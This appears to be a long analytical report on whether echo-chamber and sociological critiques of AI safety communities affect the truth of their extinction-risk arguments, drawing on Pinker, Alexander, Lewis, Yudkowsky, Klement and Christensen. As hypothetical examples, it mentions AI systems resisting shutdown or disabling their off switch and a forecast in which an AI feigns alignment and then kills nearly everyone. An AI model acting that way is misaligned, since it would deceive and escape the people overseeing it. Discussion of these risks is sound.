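# Whether echo-chamber critiques of AI safety communities bear on the truth of their risk arguments

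## The dispute and the terms it turns on

Some researchers, company executives and writers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. Many of them know one another, read the same online forums and depend on the same funders. Critics argue that the belief spreads through this social circle much as doctrine spreads through a church, and that outsiders should therefore give it less weight. Defenders reply that the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Both sides tend to be vague about what "less weight" means, and much of the disagreement comes from that vagueness.

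Two well-known writers have argued publicly over this question. On 20 September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic about AI extinction, to a debate "anywhere, anytime". Alexander complained on X that Pinker had said, or helped others say, that believers fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate as a spectator sport. He wrote that he had never called Alexander names and that Alexander was taking criticism of a claim personally: "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person." He still found most of the extinction scenarios preposterous.

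Alexander (2026) answered on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He addressed Pinker's four arguments in order, but he also called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and promised to return to that after the arguments. Pinker published a much longer reply on 23 November. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, found that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. She concluded that they differ only over what kind of thing the machine is. Robbins leaves out the complaint that started the exchange. The two men also seem to agree in principle on that complaint, since Alexander objects to attacks on believers and Pinker says he attacks only beliefs. Neither position settles whether facts about the believers could matter in some more limited way.

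In this report, "the AI safety community" means the connected researchers, forums, funders and organisations, many with roots in rationalism and effective altruism, who work on severe risks from advanced AI. Rationalism here means an internet movement devoted to clearer thinking, which grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. Effective altruism encourages people to combine compassion with evidence and reason to find the most effective ways of helping others, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition, quoted in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026). A critic writing in Reboot describes a small but vocal group of AI practitioners and academics, with a broader coalition of effective altruists around it. The community has no clear boundary or settled name. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial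 Intelligence Doomers*, people with smaller worries than extinction took up the label "AI safety", so the original group moved to "AI alignment" and then lost that label too. Many people who work on AI's harms don't want to be part of the community. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an identity-based conflict between those most concerned about AI's existing social effects and those most concerned about what powerful systems might do later.

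Community members' beliefs vary, but a common version of the risk arguments has four steps. Companies will build systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has a reliable way to ensure that such a system pursues the goals its builders intended. A system with other goals would achieve them more easily if it gathered resources and kept people from switching it off. If it were capable enough, people would fail to stop it. In his letter, Alexander defends the first step by arguing that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the one before, and that he knows of no compelling reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of human level. A reader could accept this and still reject the other three steps. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, illustrates the whole sequence with "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander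 co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system waits until its makers think they have solved alignment, cures most diseases and ends poverty, and then in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. A catastrophe estimate, which people in the field often call p(doom), is a stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Pinker reports that Alexander's is between one in five and one in three.

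### Four kinds of sociological critique

A sociological critique is a criticism of a belief based on how its holders came to believe it or why they still do. Critics of the AI safety community make four kinds, and a single essay often mixes several.

Some critiques attack the community's character or way of life. The bluntest is Gyges's *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026). A more detailed one is *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), by the philosopher Émile Torres, who belonged to the movement for ten years. Torres calls effective altruism a dangerous cult and cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency magnate now serving 25 years in prison, whom the philosopher William MacAskill had encouraged to get rich so that he could give to charity. Torres adds that an organisation MacAskill co-founded spent $18.5 million on what Torres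 calls a castle, while the movement's leaders advertised their modest habits. If all of this is accurate, a donor would want to know it, but it has very little to do with whether people could control a machine more capable than they are.

Other critics allege a motive. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Elon Musk, who is building a rival system, called the affair a psy-op (Duncan 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*). Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, collects the motives that critics attribute to AI companies. Some say the companies talk up the danger because customers will assume that a product powerful enough to end the world can handle office work. Others say they want to distract from present harms. The most popular account is regulatory capture, in which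 rules written in the name of safety shut out smaller competitors. A motive matters to the extent that it would have produced the same warning whether or not the danger was real. Coxon gave up his shares by resigning two months before they vested, and Alexander points out that the heads of these companies were issuing the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Both facts fit badly with a plan to raise the share price, though neither rules out other motives, such as status or a sense of mission. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, also questions the accusers' motives.

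A critic may instead accuse the community of driving out dissent. In 2021 the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, which criticised the methods scholars use to study threats to human survival, including AI. Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the pair had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, partly because of arguments about whether the movement's funders would turn against them. She said some readers privately agreed with the paper but asked her not to attach their names to it. If this is common, the community agrees less than it appears to from outside. Cremer was involved in the dispute, and her account of this one case cannot establish how common such private agreement is.

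The remaining kind concerns shared sources. Its best-known statement is also Pinker's, from a 2023 email discussion that the political writer Richard Hanania published (his *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* explains how it came about). Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted the passage, in which Pinker wrote that people who discuss existential threats from AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. As he describes it, the habit is to start with a couple of assumptions and add doubtful steps until the conclusion goes far beyond anything experience supports.

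Pinker makes two complaints in that sentence. The one about habit is an objection to the arguments themselves, and anyone can check it without knowing who wrote them. If a conclusion needs four steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the conclusion has about a 41 per cent chance of being right. At 60 per cent per step, that falls to about 13 per cent. A defender can reply by arguing for higher figures, or by arguing that several separate routes lead to the same disaster, so that their chances partly add up. The other complaint, in the parenthesis about membership, is sociological. If the same few hundred people make up all three communities, the agreement between those communities is closer to one opinion than to three.

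Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, tries to quantify the overlap. An engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who works with about 150 people at a time and changes jobs every few years has some 600 colleagues over a decade. If each of them has 600 colleagues too, the product is 360,000, roughly the region's whole engineering workforce. He infers that oversight drawn from such a pool is "independent in name only". As he acknowledges, the calculation ignores shared colleagues, so it overstates how much of the region anyone can reach and understates how interconnected a small scene becomes. It also counts acquaintances, who may not have influenced each other's opinions. Showing how many of the community's opinions trace back to a few writers would take different evidence. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, argues that major outlets keep giving space to people from one movement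 and that many journalists seem to know little about where its outlook came from. A reader who sees four warnings in four publications may then count four independent sources, when a better-informed reader would count fewer.

### Terms from philosophy

The standard reply to these critiques is that they commit the genetic fallacy, which is treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he came up with the ring structure of benzene while dozing, when he pictured a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are a poor source of chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure. A close relative of this fallacy, which C. S. Lewis jokingly named Bulverism, comes up often in the AI debate. A critic who claims only that a belief's origin affects how much to trust it does not commit the genetic fallacy, but still needs to explain how much the origin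 matters and why.

"Echo chamber" has a narrower meaning in philosophy than in newspapers. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, distinguishes two things that people usually confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble do not hear relevant outside voices, often simply because of habit and their choice of friends. Members of an echo chamber may hear those voices but have learned to distrust them, and the beliefs that mark someone as a member include reasons for the distrust. A bubble bursts when somebody brings in the missing arguments, but fresh criticism can leave members of an echo chamber more convinced, because they expected outsiders to disagree and already have an explanation for it.

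Pinker's remark about shared membership describes something closer to a bubble, while critics who use the word "cult" mean something closer to an echo chamber. The two claims require different evidence. Alexander's point-by-point reply to Pinker suggests that outside objections reach him. It is much weaker evidence of how far he, or anyone else in the community, trusts the people who raise them, and trust is central to Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber. Neither definition depends on whether the members' beliefs are true, so the members of an echo chamber could be right about what they agree on.

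Philosophers also distinguish two sorts of evidence. First-order evidence bears on the question itself, here whether advanced AI would be dangerous. A test in which an AI system disables its own off switch would be first-order evidence. Higher-order evidence bears on how reliably someone has judged the first-order evidence. The usual illustration is a pilot who calculates that the plane has enough fuel to reach a further airport, then learns that the cabin is low on oxygen, which impairs reasoning without the victim noticing. The fuel reading hasn't changed and the arithmetic may be faultless, but the pilot should still be less sure of the answer. Sociological critiques of AI safety communities are mostly attempts to supply higher-order evidence.

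Evidence of this sort typically works by undercutting, which means removing a reason for a belief without giving a reason to think the belief false. The philosopher John Pollock, who made the distinction standard, used the example of an object that looks red. An observer who learns that a red lamp is shining on the object can no longer judge its color by how it looks, but it may still be red. Showing that it isn't would take further evidence, such as a photograph of it in daylight.

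### Three conclusions a critic might draw

With these terms it is possible to say what a critique of the community could establish if its facts were right. There are three candidates, and they need very different amounts of support:

1. The claim is false: advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe of this kind.
2. The people who believe the claim are not justified in believing it.
3. Their agreement should not impress anyone else.

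To conclude that the claim is false, a critic has to show that communities like this one tend to be wrong more often than right on questions like this one. Undercutting only returns people to what they would have thought had they never heard of the community. Someone who began by thinking extinction by machine absurd will think so again, and may feel that the critique has refuted the risk arguments. But that confidence comes from their starting view, which needs its own defence.

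Some believers are more open than others to the charge that they are not justified. A person is open to it if they hold the view because their friends do and would have held the opposite view in other company. Someone who has worked through the argument and can answer objections is much less open to it, although people dispute whether working through the argument is enough. Even an unjustified belief may be true, as a lucky guess may be.

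The conclusion about agreement is the most modest, and it can hold even where every believer is justified. If a hundred passengers expect a train at noon because they have all read the same timetable, each has a good reason. But a newcomer who asks all hundred learns no more than the timetable would have told them, and if it contains a misprint, all hundred are wrong. Estimates are independent when their errors are unrelated, so that each one adds information to the others. The passengers' estimates are not independent because they share a source. Deference, which means adopting a view or moving towards it because someone else holds it, is another way a group can lose independence. This conclusion falls outside Pinker's contrast between attacking an idea and attacking a person, because it criticizes neither. It also makes no difference to a reader who never relied on the community's agreement.

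Several of the recent critics make a different argument, about whether the community should be trusted to manage AI risk. Duncan heads a part of his second essay "A reference check is not an ad hominem", and he separates the community's claim that its members are the people to trust with keeping AI safe from its claim that AI is very likely to kill everyone. He judges the first by their record, which he thinks is poor. He rejects the second on its merits as wrong or wildly overconfident, arguing that there is no base rate to calibrate such a probability against. So he does not infer from the way people in Berkeley live that the danger is unreal. Gyges's line that "These people shouldn't make policy" also appears to be a judgment about who should hold power. Someone unfit to manage a danger can still be right about it, so winning that argument does not establish any of the three conclusions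 about belief.

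## The case for judging the arguments on their merits alone

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Neither depends on who makes the argument. If a member of the AI safety community and a critic of it each wrote out the same argument that more capable machines would lead to human extinction, the two versions would be equally sound or equally unsound. Each step in the risk arguments is at best probable, but the same principle applies, because a body of evidence supports a conclusion to the same degree no matter who cites it.

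Philosophers of science have drawn a related distinction between how a claim originates and how it is tested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton thought a proposition was secured partly by being reached in the right way. In the nineteenth century, it became more common to think that investigators judge a hypothesis by comparing its consequences with what they observe. William Whewell wrote in 1840 that discovery starts with "some happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin", which the scientist then has to develop and test. On this view, the thought can come from anywhere because it is tested afterward.

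In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the distinction its standard modern names, the context of discovery and the context of justification. Arabatzis explains in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery* that Reichenbach left discovery to historians, psychologists and sociologists and thought logical analysis could not be applied to it. Under this division, a sociologist could find out why the idea of a machine takeover occurred to certain people in California and spread among their friends, but someone else, with different evidence, would have to find out whether the idea is right.

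Later philosophers argued about where to draw the line between the contexts of discovery and justification, and Arabatzis, as his title suggests, doubts that anyone can separate them cleanly. Much of the dispute concerns whether discovery has a rational method of its own and whether philosophers ought to study it. A defender of the risk arguments could concede that it does and that they should, and still maintain that a hypothesis with a strange origin may pass every test.

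### Bulverism

In 1941 the literary scholar and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be wrong, without first refuting him. Lewis named it after an imaginary five-year-old, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and the boy concludes that he never needs to refute anyone.

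Lewis's more serious example is a bank balance. Someone who has just done their accounts believes they have a lot of money in the bank, and a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend can find out whether the money is there only by checking the arithmetic, not by studying the believer's psychology. The psychology is relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case the wish may help to explain the mistake.

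Lewis lets a critic explain why intelligent people believed an argument, but only after showing that the argument fails. Pinker attached his remark about shared membership to an objection about piling up doubtful steps. By Lewis's rule, he can use the remark only once that objection has succeeded. Someone who says that AI executives predict extinction to raise their share price, and concludes from this alone that there is no danger, is doing what Bulver did.

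The historian Clarence Carson thought the habit had spread through whole schools of thought. *Evading The Issue* (Carson, 1984) repeats two of Lewis's examples, those of the Freudian who puts admiration for Elizabeth I down to a mother complex and the Marxist who puts support for economic freedom down to class interest. In Carson's view, people's reasons for holding a belief become interesting mainly after someone has shown the belief to be false. He also admits that other propositions might have suited his purpose better, which matters more than he allows. A sum has one answer that anyone can check in a few minutes, but deciding whether Elizabeth was a great queen requires weighing a mass of evidence, and careful historians might weigh it differently. The risk arguments are more like the question about Elizabeth than the bank balance.

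### How an argument can make its author irrelevant

Lewis offers a rule for debate, but he does not explain why trust in a speaker, which is often reasonable, should stop counting once we have done the sum. The rationalist writer Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to explain this with probability theory in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), which begins with a man called Arthur who hears two surprising statements about rocks. Arthur thinks the statement from Barry, a famous geologist, is 90 per cent likely to be true. He gives 10 per cent to the one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes.

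Arthur then hears two surprising statements about physics. David supports his with a detailed explanation and references, while Ernie's explanation depends on several leaps of faith. Both men say they have given the best explanation they can. Arthur again judges the first statement 90 per cent likely to be true and the second 10 per cent.

So far, authority and argument seem to work the same way. Yudkowsky then adds the information missing from each story. Barry and Charles both present full technical cases, which are equally good and have references that check out. David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, whether they are both physicists or both clowns. If Arthur can follow the technical material, Barry's greater authority now gives him at most a small advantage over Charles. David still has a large advantage over Ernie because his argument is better, even though Arthur knows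 their credentials are equal.

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a garden sprinkler. Suppose it runs for a tenth of the night, and that while it runs there is a 90 per cent chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9 per cent. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should say 90 per cent, and noticing that it is dark shouldn't change that figure, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. In probability theory, the sprinkler is said to "screen off" the night.

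He thinks expert opinion forms a chain of the same sort:

truth of the claim → strength of the argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments, and experts who meet good arguments tend to accept them. An expert's belief is therefore a clue that a good argument exists, and the argument is a clue that the claim is true. A reader who already has the argument doesn't need a clue to its existence. In symbols:

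P(claim | argument, authority) = P(claim | argument)

Once the reader knows the argument, the authority's support doesn't change the probability that the claim is true. This assumes that the authority's support rests only on that argument. An expert who had other evidence, such as private data left out of the argument, would still have something to add.

Suppose that 80 of 400 surprising claims are true. Fifty of the true claims and 40 of the false ones have strong arguments, because a strong argument can still have a false conclusion. An expert who considers only the strength of the arguments endorses 90 per cent of the claims with strong arguments and 10 per cent of those with weak ones.

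| What the reader knows | True claims | False claims | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| The expert endorses it | 48 | 64 | 43% |
| The argument is strong | 50 | 40 | 56% |
| The argument is strong and the expert endorses the claim | 45 | 36 | 56% |
| The argument is strong and the expert does not endorse the claim | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| The argument is weak | 30 | 280 | 10% |
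| The argument is weak and the expert endorses the claim | 3 | 28 | 10% |

The expert endorses 60 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones, so an endorsement is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 3). For a reader who knows only that the expert agrees, this raises the probability that the claim is true from 20 to 43 per cent. Among claims with strong arguments, however, the expert endorses 90 per cent of both the true and the false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the endorsement is no further evidence for a reader who already knows the argument is strong.

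Now suppose the reader discovers that the expert never looked at any arguments and was only repeating friends' beliefs, whether or not they were true. Someone who had relied on the endorsement should go from 43 per cent back to 20. Someone who had already found the argument strong was at 56 per cent and stays there. A defender of the risk arguments can therefore accept everything the critics say about friendships, funders and deference, and agree that it should trouble people who believe on trust, but deny that it should sway anyone who has read the arguments.

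### The charge in use

Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, lists many of what he called outside arguments, which concern what belief in superintelligence does to people. Cegłowski described the belief as a religion whose followers expect to build their own god, with the usual urgency and need for money. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily (2023) reprinted, he explained why he did not simply invite his audience to read the other side. He warned that many believers are so clever that they can "argue you into the ground", and he compared them to people in funny robes who turn up at the door with news of a UFO.

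The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a point-by-point reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It grants that looking like a crank should count against someone at first. But if one apparent crank can give good reasons for expecting human-level AI within a century and another can't give any for expecting a UFO, a listener who has heard them both has little further use for first impressions. In MIRI's example, a personal attack works as well on a clown who says that 2+2=4 as on one who says that 2+2=5, whereas "what you said implies 0=1" works only on the clown who is wrong. Listeners could also have dismissed the crop scientist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives, because almost nobody in history could credibly make such a claim.

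The clown example supports a weaker conclusion than MIRI needs. If groups that behave like cults are wrong more often than other groups, then cult-like behaviour is weak evidence against a group's claims, as MIRI's concession about cranks implies. MIRI's reply is stronger where it borrows Yudkowsky's point that this evidence adds nothing once the listener has weighed the arguments.

In a 2017 LessWrong discussion of the post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a commenter reported that most machine-learning researchers regard people who worry about superintelligence as "uneducated cranks addled by sci fi", and called this a perception problem. A sceptic replied that it isn't a perception problem if the perception is correct.

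When a defender of Yudkowsky objected, the sceptic conceded that the caricature was not literally true, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the worry famous, is very well educated. The sceptic still thought the worry misguided. When asked where Yudkowsky and the others go wrong, the sceptic put off answering and first argued that the caricature was partly true. The sceptic wrote that almost all current concern depended in some way on Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and that Bostrom's concern had almost certainly come from Yudkowsky, who lacked formal education and had probably taken a good deal from science fiction.

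The defender called this the genetic fallacy and Bulverism, and told the sceptic to address Yudkowsky's published arguments. The sceptic replied that Bulverism, Lewis's term, applies to people who assume an error without arguing for it, and that the sceptic had reasons and had offered to give them. Science fiction had come up only because the defender had asked whether the caricature held any truth. In a separate comment, the sceptic gave a reason unrelated to anyone's reading habits, arguing that an AI would learn from human history and culture as it developed, so its values would probably be largely human.

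The sceptic discussed the origins of Yudkowsky's ideas before giving any argument, which is the order Lewis objected to, but never offered those origins as proof that he was wrong. The defender is right, though, that the remark about science fiction adds nothing to the sceptic's case, because what Yudkowsky read as a boy doesn't make the argument about human values any weaker. Yudkowsky also rejects fiction as evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complains that when he raises advanced AI, people respond more than half the time by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The essay can't show where his own ideas came from, but if Reichenbach's division holds, their origin doesn't affect whether they are justified.

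The sceptic's remark about Bostrom is more useful because it matters to readers who had counted Bostrom and Yudkowsky as two separate sources, though it has no bearing on whether the concern is justified. The defender's best answer was to name Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who raised similar worries and died before either man was born.

Another commenter defended attention to origins more directly, saying that peer review would be silly if an idea's history had no bearing on whether to believe it. One possible reply, based on Yudkowsky's chain, is that referees are useful because they check arguments, so a reader who could do the same checking would learn little from their approval, though most readers can't.

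### What Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky gives a belief's origins more weight than his defender did. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2008) finds it strange at first that judging a belief by its origins is listed as a fallacy. People trust a move that the chess computer Deep Blue recommends because they know how its program searches for moves, even though they can't repeat the search themselves. He asks what determines how reliable a belief is, if not its causes.

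Yudkowsky answers that the original cause of a belief is different from its present support, meaning everything now known for and against it. If Kekulé's daydream had been the only reason to believe in the benzene ring, chemists would have been right to doubt the ring. Experiments have since established the structure so firmly that the daydream no longer matters. Yudkowsky says the same would be true if the idea had come from random computer images, or from a spiritualist who turned out to be a fraud.

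Without evidence that clear, he says, people do need to pay attention to sources. They should give experts in a respectable field more credence than laypeople, and distrust anyone with untrustworthy motives who can't offer an argument independent of their own authority. At the suggestion of a reader, Hal Finney, he calls the legitimate version of this reasoning the "genetic heuristic". He also says that people who lose faith in a source that shaped their thinking should reopen every belief they got from it, without rejecting those beliefs automatically, and be extremely suspicious if all of them survive. On this advice, a reader who learned about AI risk on LessWrong and has since come to distrust it should reconsider the risk arguments from the start.

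The two essays differ slightly on when a claim's source stops mattering. In the first, a good enough technical argument makes authority almost irrelevant. In the second, the example of a claim whose origin no longer matters is the structure of benzene, which experiments have settled. The risk arguments concern machines more capable than any that exist, so they can be highly technical and still lack that experimental support. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is that technical arguments, if they exist, "get priority" over psychoanalysis of the people involved, which is a weaker claim than saying that nothing else counts.

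### The condition

Arthur can ignore Barry's fame only because he understands the geology. Without that understanding, Yudkowsky writes, the technical arguments are "just impressive noises", and Arthur must again rely on trusting the speaker. The argument must also include everything that persuaded the expert, including any authorities the expert relied on, which is why Ernie has to give the best explanation he can.

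Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone meets these requirements perfectly. A good authority is more likely than a poor one to know about counterevidence that the argument omits, and hearing the argument won't reveal the omission. Some steps also require judgment that takes thirty years to acquire. He accepts that people should believe the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more readily than him when both make the same statement about probability. But algebra can be checked almost as directly as the bank balance in Lewis's example, and Yudkowsky reports finding a small error in one of Jaynes's books "because algebra trumps authority".

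In the comments under *Argument Screens Off Authority*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that full technical cases, presented to people who can understand them, exist in only a few areas. He added that what someone presents as their argument is often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people usually err in the other direction and defer too much even when they can partly evaluate the arguments. He also named global warming as a subject on which his advice fails, because so many different observations bear on it that a person who tries to check the evidence alone will do even worse than one who tries to decide which authority to trust.

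Defenders of this position have to say whether AI risk is more like algebra or more like the climate. MIRI's reply to Cegłowski concedes that severe risks allow little testing, so people who study them must rely heavily on abstract argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text for a critic to answer, which makes it hard for a reader to find the argument they are supposed to assess.

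The position therefore holds only if the reader can assess the argument fully, including whatever its author left out. For a reader who falls somewhat short of that, an expert's endorsement is still evidence. Suppose a reader of the 400 claims judges the strength of an argument correctly four times out of five, and that these mistakes are independent of the expert's. When an argument looks strong to this reader, the expert's endorsement still has a likelihood ratio of about 2. This ratio falls to 1 only for a reader who never misjudges an argument.

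## The case for treating the origin of a belief as evidence

*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) describes several legitimate ways of judging a belief by its cause, though Klement, like many university teachers, warns his students against the practice. Suppose someone with perfect eyesight looks at a mat a few feet away in daylight and comes to believe that there is a cat on it. A person in the next room who knows only how that belief came about has a good reason to share it.

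### Reliable, unreliable and anti-reliable processes

In this example, the cat helps cause the belief that it is there. A belief caused partly by the fact it describes must be true, but Klement admits that nobody can argue this way without already knowing the fact. This kind of argument can't support an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because a disaster that hasn't happened can't have caused anyone to expect it. Klement's looser version requires only a cause that makes the belief likely to be true. If an engineer starts to fear losing control of AI systems after watching one disable its own off switch, the engineer's belief has that kind of cause.

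Klement also accepts arguments that support a belief by showing that it came from a reliable process, meaning one that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. A defender of the risk arguments could point to a forecaster who has been right for ten years about what new AI systems would be able to do. But that forecaster may still be poor at predicting whether people will stay in control of those systems, and nobody has a record of correct predictions about human extinction.

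Arguing from a belief's origin to its falsehood is harder. Wishful thinking is unreliable, and so is a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. But Klement says even the toy is right half the time. Critics who proved that everyone in the AI safety community believes in the danger because of friends and funding would still have no evidence that the belief is false.

For that, the process has to be anti-reliable, meaning it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare, though he mentions teenagers who are determined to disagree with their parents about everything and trust in an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions. An astrologer who predicts only new love or trouble at work is merely unreliable, because so many events would fit. Forecasts about AI differ in the same way. A dated scenario such as "AI 2027"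 is almost certain to be wrong in some details, but the general claim that AI could kill everyone doesn't depend on those details.

In a stranger case, the fact that makes a belief false also causes it. Klement imagines mirrors that make a cat under the mat appear to be on top of it. Similarly, a chatbot might obey a user's request for a menacing speech about overthrowing humanity, and a reader might take the speech as proof that the chatbot is disobedient. Such cases could explain a few mistaken fears about AI, but hardly a whole community's.

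The long history of predictions of human extinction is a poor test of anti-reliability, though a critic might cite it. Every such prediction whose date has passed has been wrong, but survivors would see only failures however reliable the predictors were, because nobody would be left to record a success. Predictions of smaller disasters would make a fairer test.

Another problem with Klement's definition of anti-reliability is that it concerns how often a process produces false beliefs, which depends partly on how many of the claims it deals with are false to begin with. Suppose a reader thinks one in twenty alarming claims of a certain kind is true, and then learns that a group believes one of them. Whether the reader should now consider that claim more likely depends on whether the group accepts true claims more readily than false ones.

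| Share of true claims the group believes | Share of false claims the group believes | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a claim the group believes is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 14% |
| 40% | 40% | 1 | 5% |
| 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 2% |

The group in the top row is wrong about roughly six of every seven alarming claims it believes, but its belief nearly triples the chance that a claim is true. A smoke alarm that usually goes off because of burnt toast is worth heeding for the same reason. A critic who shows that communities like this one have mostly been wrong has given a reason to expect them to be wrong again, but hasn't shown that their belief counts against the claim, which would require the group to resemble the one in the bottom row.

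Very few sociological critiques try to show that a belief's origin makes it more likely to be false. Alexander complained that Pinker had helped others say that people fear AI only because they are male. Klement mentions in a note that some feminist authors might be arguing that male bias usually leads to false beliefs, but that Margaret Crouch, the philosopher who suggested this reading, saw serious problems with the argument. Being male would count against the fear of AI only if it made people more likely to fear the technology if it were harmless than if it were dangerous.

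### Explaining why so many able people believe it

People seldom know exactly what caused a belief, even one of their own, so they usually have to infer the cause. Klement, writing before the 2004 Olympics, imagines feeling sure that the games will be in Athens without remembering where he learned it. He knows he doesn't form beliefs like this by guessing. The best explanation is that he got it from a newspaper or some other reliable source, so the belief is probably true.

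Philosophers call inference to the best explanation "abduction". Klement calls the Olympics argument "self-referential abduction" because it infers the truth of a belief from the belief's existence. He thinks people argue like this more often than logicians have noticed. Some of his students defend Christianity by saying that the best explanation for the scriptures, and for the long tradition of belief in them, is that the events they describe took place. Others could say that people share so many moral intuitions because there are moral truths for them to perceive. Klement doesn't endorse either argument.

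Anyone who argues in this way uses a claim about the cause of the belief as a premise, so an opponent may attack that premise. A sceptic can answer the argument for Christianity by proposing that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the tradition better. This is a legitimate reply to the argument, although a remark about wishful thinking would be a textbook genetic fallacy on its own. If the sceptic's explanation is better, the argument fails, but Christianity may still be true because the sceptic has only removed one reason for believing it.

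Klement does not discuss AI, but people often defend the risk arguments with the same kind of inference, saying that if so many able people are worried, there is probably something to worry about. Cegłowski comes close to accepting this at the start of his Idle Words talk, where he says that enough people take the scenario seriously that "we have to take them seriously", and names Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Much of the rest of the talk offers another explanation for their belief. Boing Boing (2016) recommended the talk as an account of how a "fundamentally evidence-free, fuzzy idea" had taken hold of so many otherwise brilliant people.

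Such an explanation has to fit the people whose belief impressed the listener. Friendship and shared reading may explain why a young programmer in Berkeley fears AI, but they don't explain well why Hawking did. A wish to raise the share price might explain a chief executive's warning, but not Jacob Coxon's, because he gave up Anthropic shares by resigning.

Even if a social explanation of a belief is correct, the fact that people hold the belief can still be evidence that it is true. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer got the belief from other people, who got it from doctors, who got it from studies of smokers. A critic has to trace the belief to its source and show that it didn't start with something like those studies. The sceptic on LessWrong who traced Bostrom's concern back to science fiction was attempting this. If that history is right, it is a good answer to someone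 who cites Bostrom's eminence.

### Evidence about one's own judgement

Even a person who never appeals to anyone else's opinion relies on their own. Klement imagines finishing an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wondering whether he has really proved it. Although the proof itself has nothing to do with him, his confidence that it contains no mistake depends on how good he is at noticing mistakes. He allows that stress, lack of time or pressure to publish could justifiably reduce that confidence.

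Such facts are higher-order evidence, like the pilot's lack of oxygen. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) describes a medical resident who becomes less confident in a diagnosis and decides to recheck it after a nurse points out that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* gives an example closer to a catastrophe estimate, in which someone draws a conclusion from statistical evidence and then learns that they are bad at statistics.

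Christensen applies this even to a puzzle with a certain answer. All bulls are fierce, and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so Ferdinand is not a bull. Someone who has just worked this out learns that their coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, while feeling normal. Christensen thinks their confidence in the answer should fall sharply, even if they are among the 20 per cent whom the drug doesn't affect. It would seem unreasonable for that person to bet heavily on the answer, or to work out a critical patient's dose without asking someone to check it.

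Someone who learns that their judgment may be distorted has to set aside, or "bracket", reasons that may be good and that they may understand well. Ordinary undercutting evidence doesn't require that. Christensen imagines a juror who has convincing evidence, including video, that a man called Jocko committed a murder. If the juror learns that Jocko has an identical twin who shares every incriminating characteristic, the evidence no longer points to Jocko for anyone who knows about the twin. If the juror instead learns that somebody has slipped them a drug that distorts how they assess explanations, the evidence against Jocko is as strong as ever, but the juror can't rely on their own sense of how strong it is, though a fellow juror who took no drug still can.

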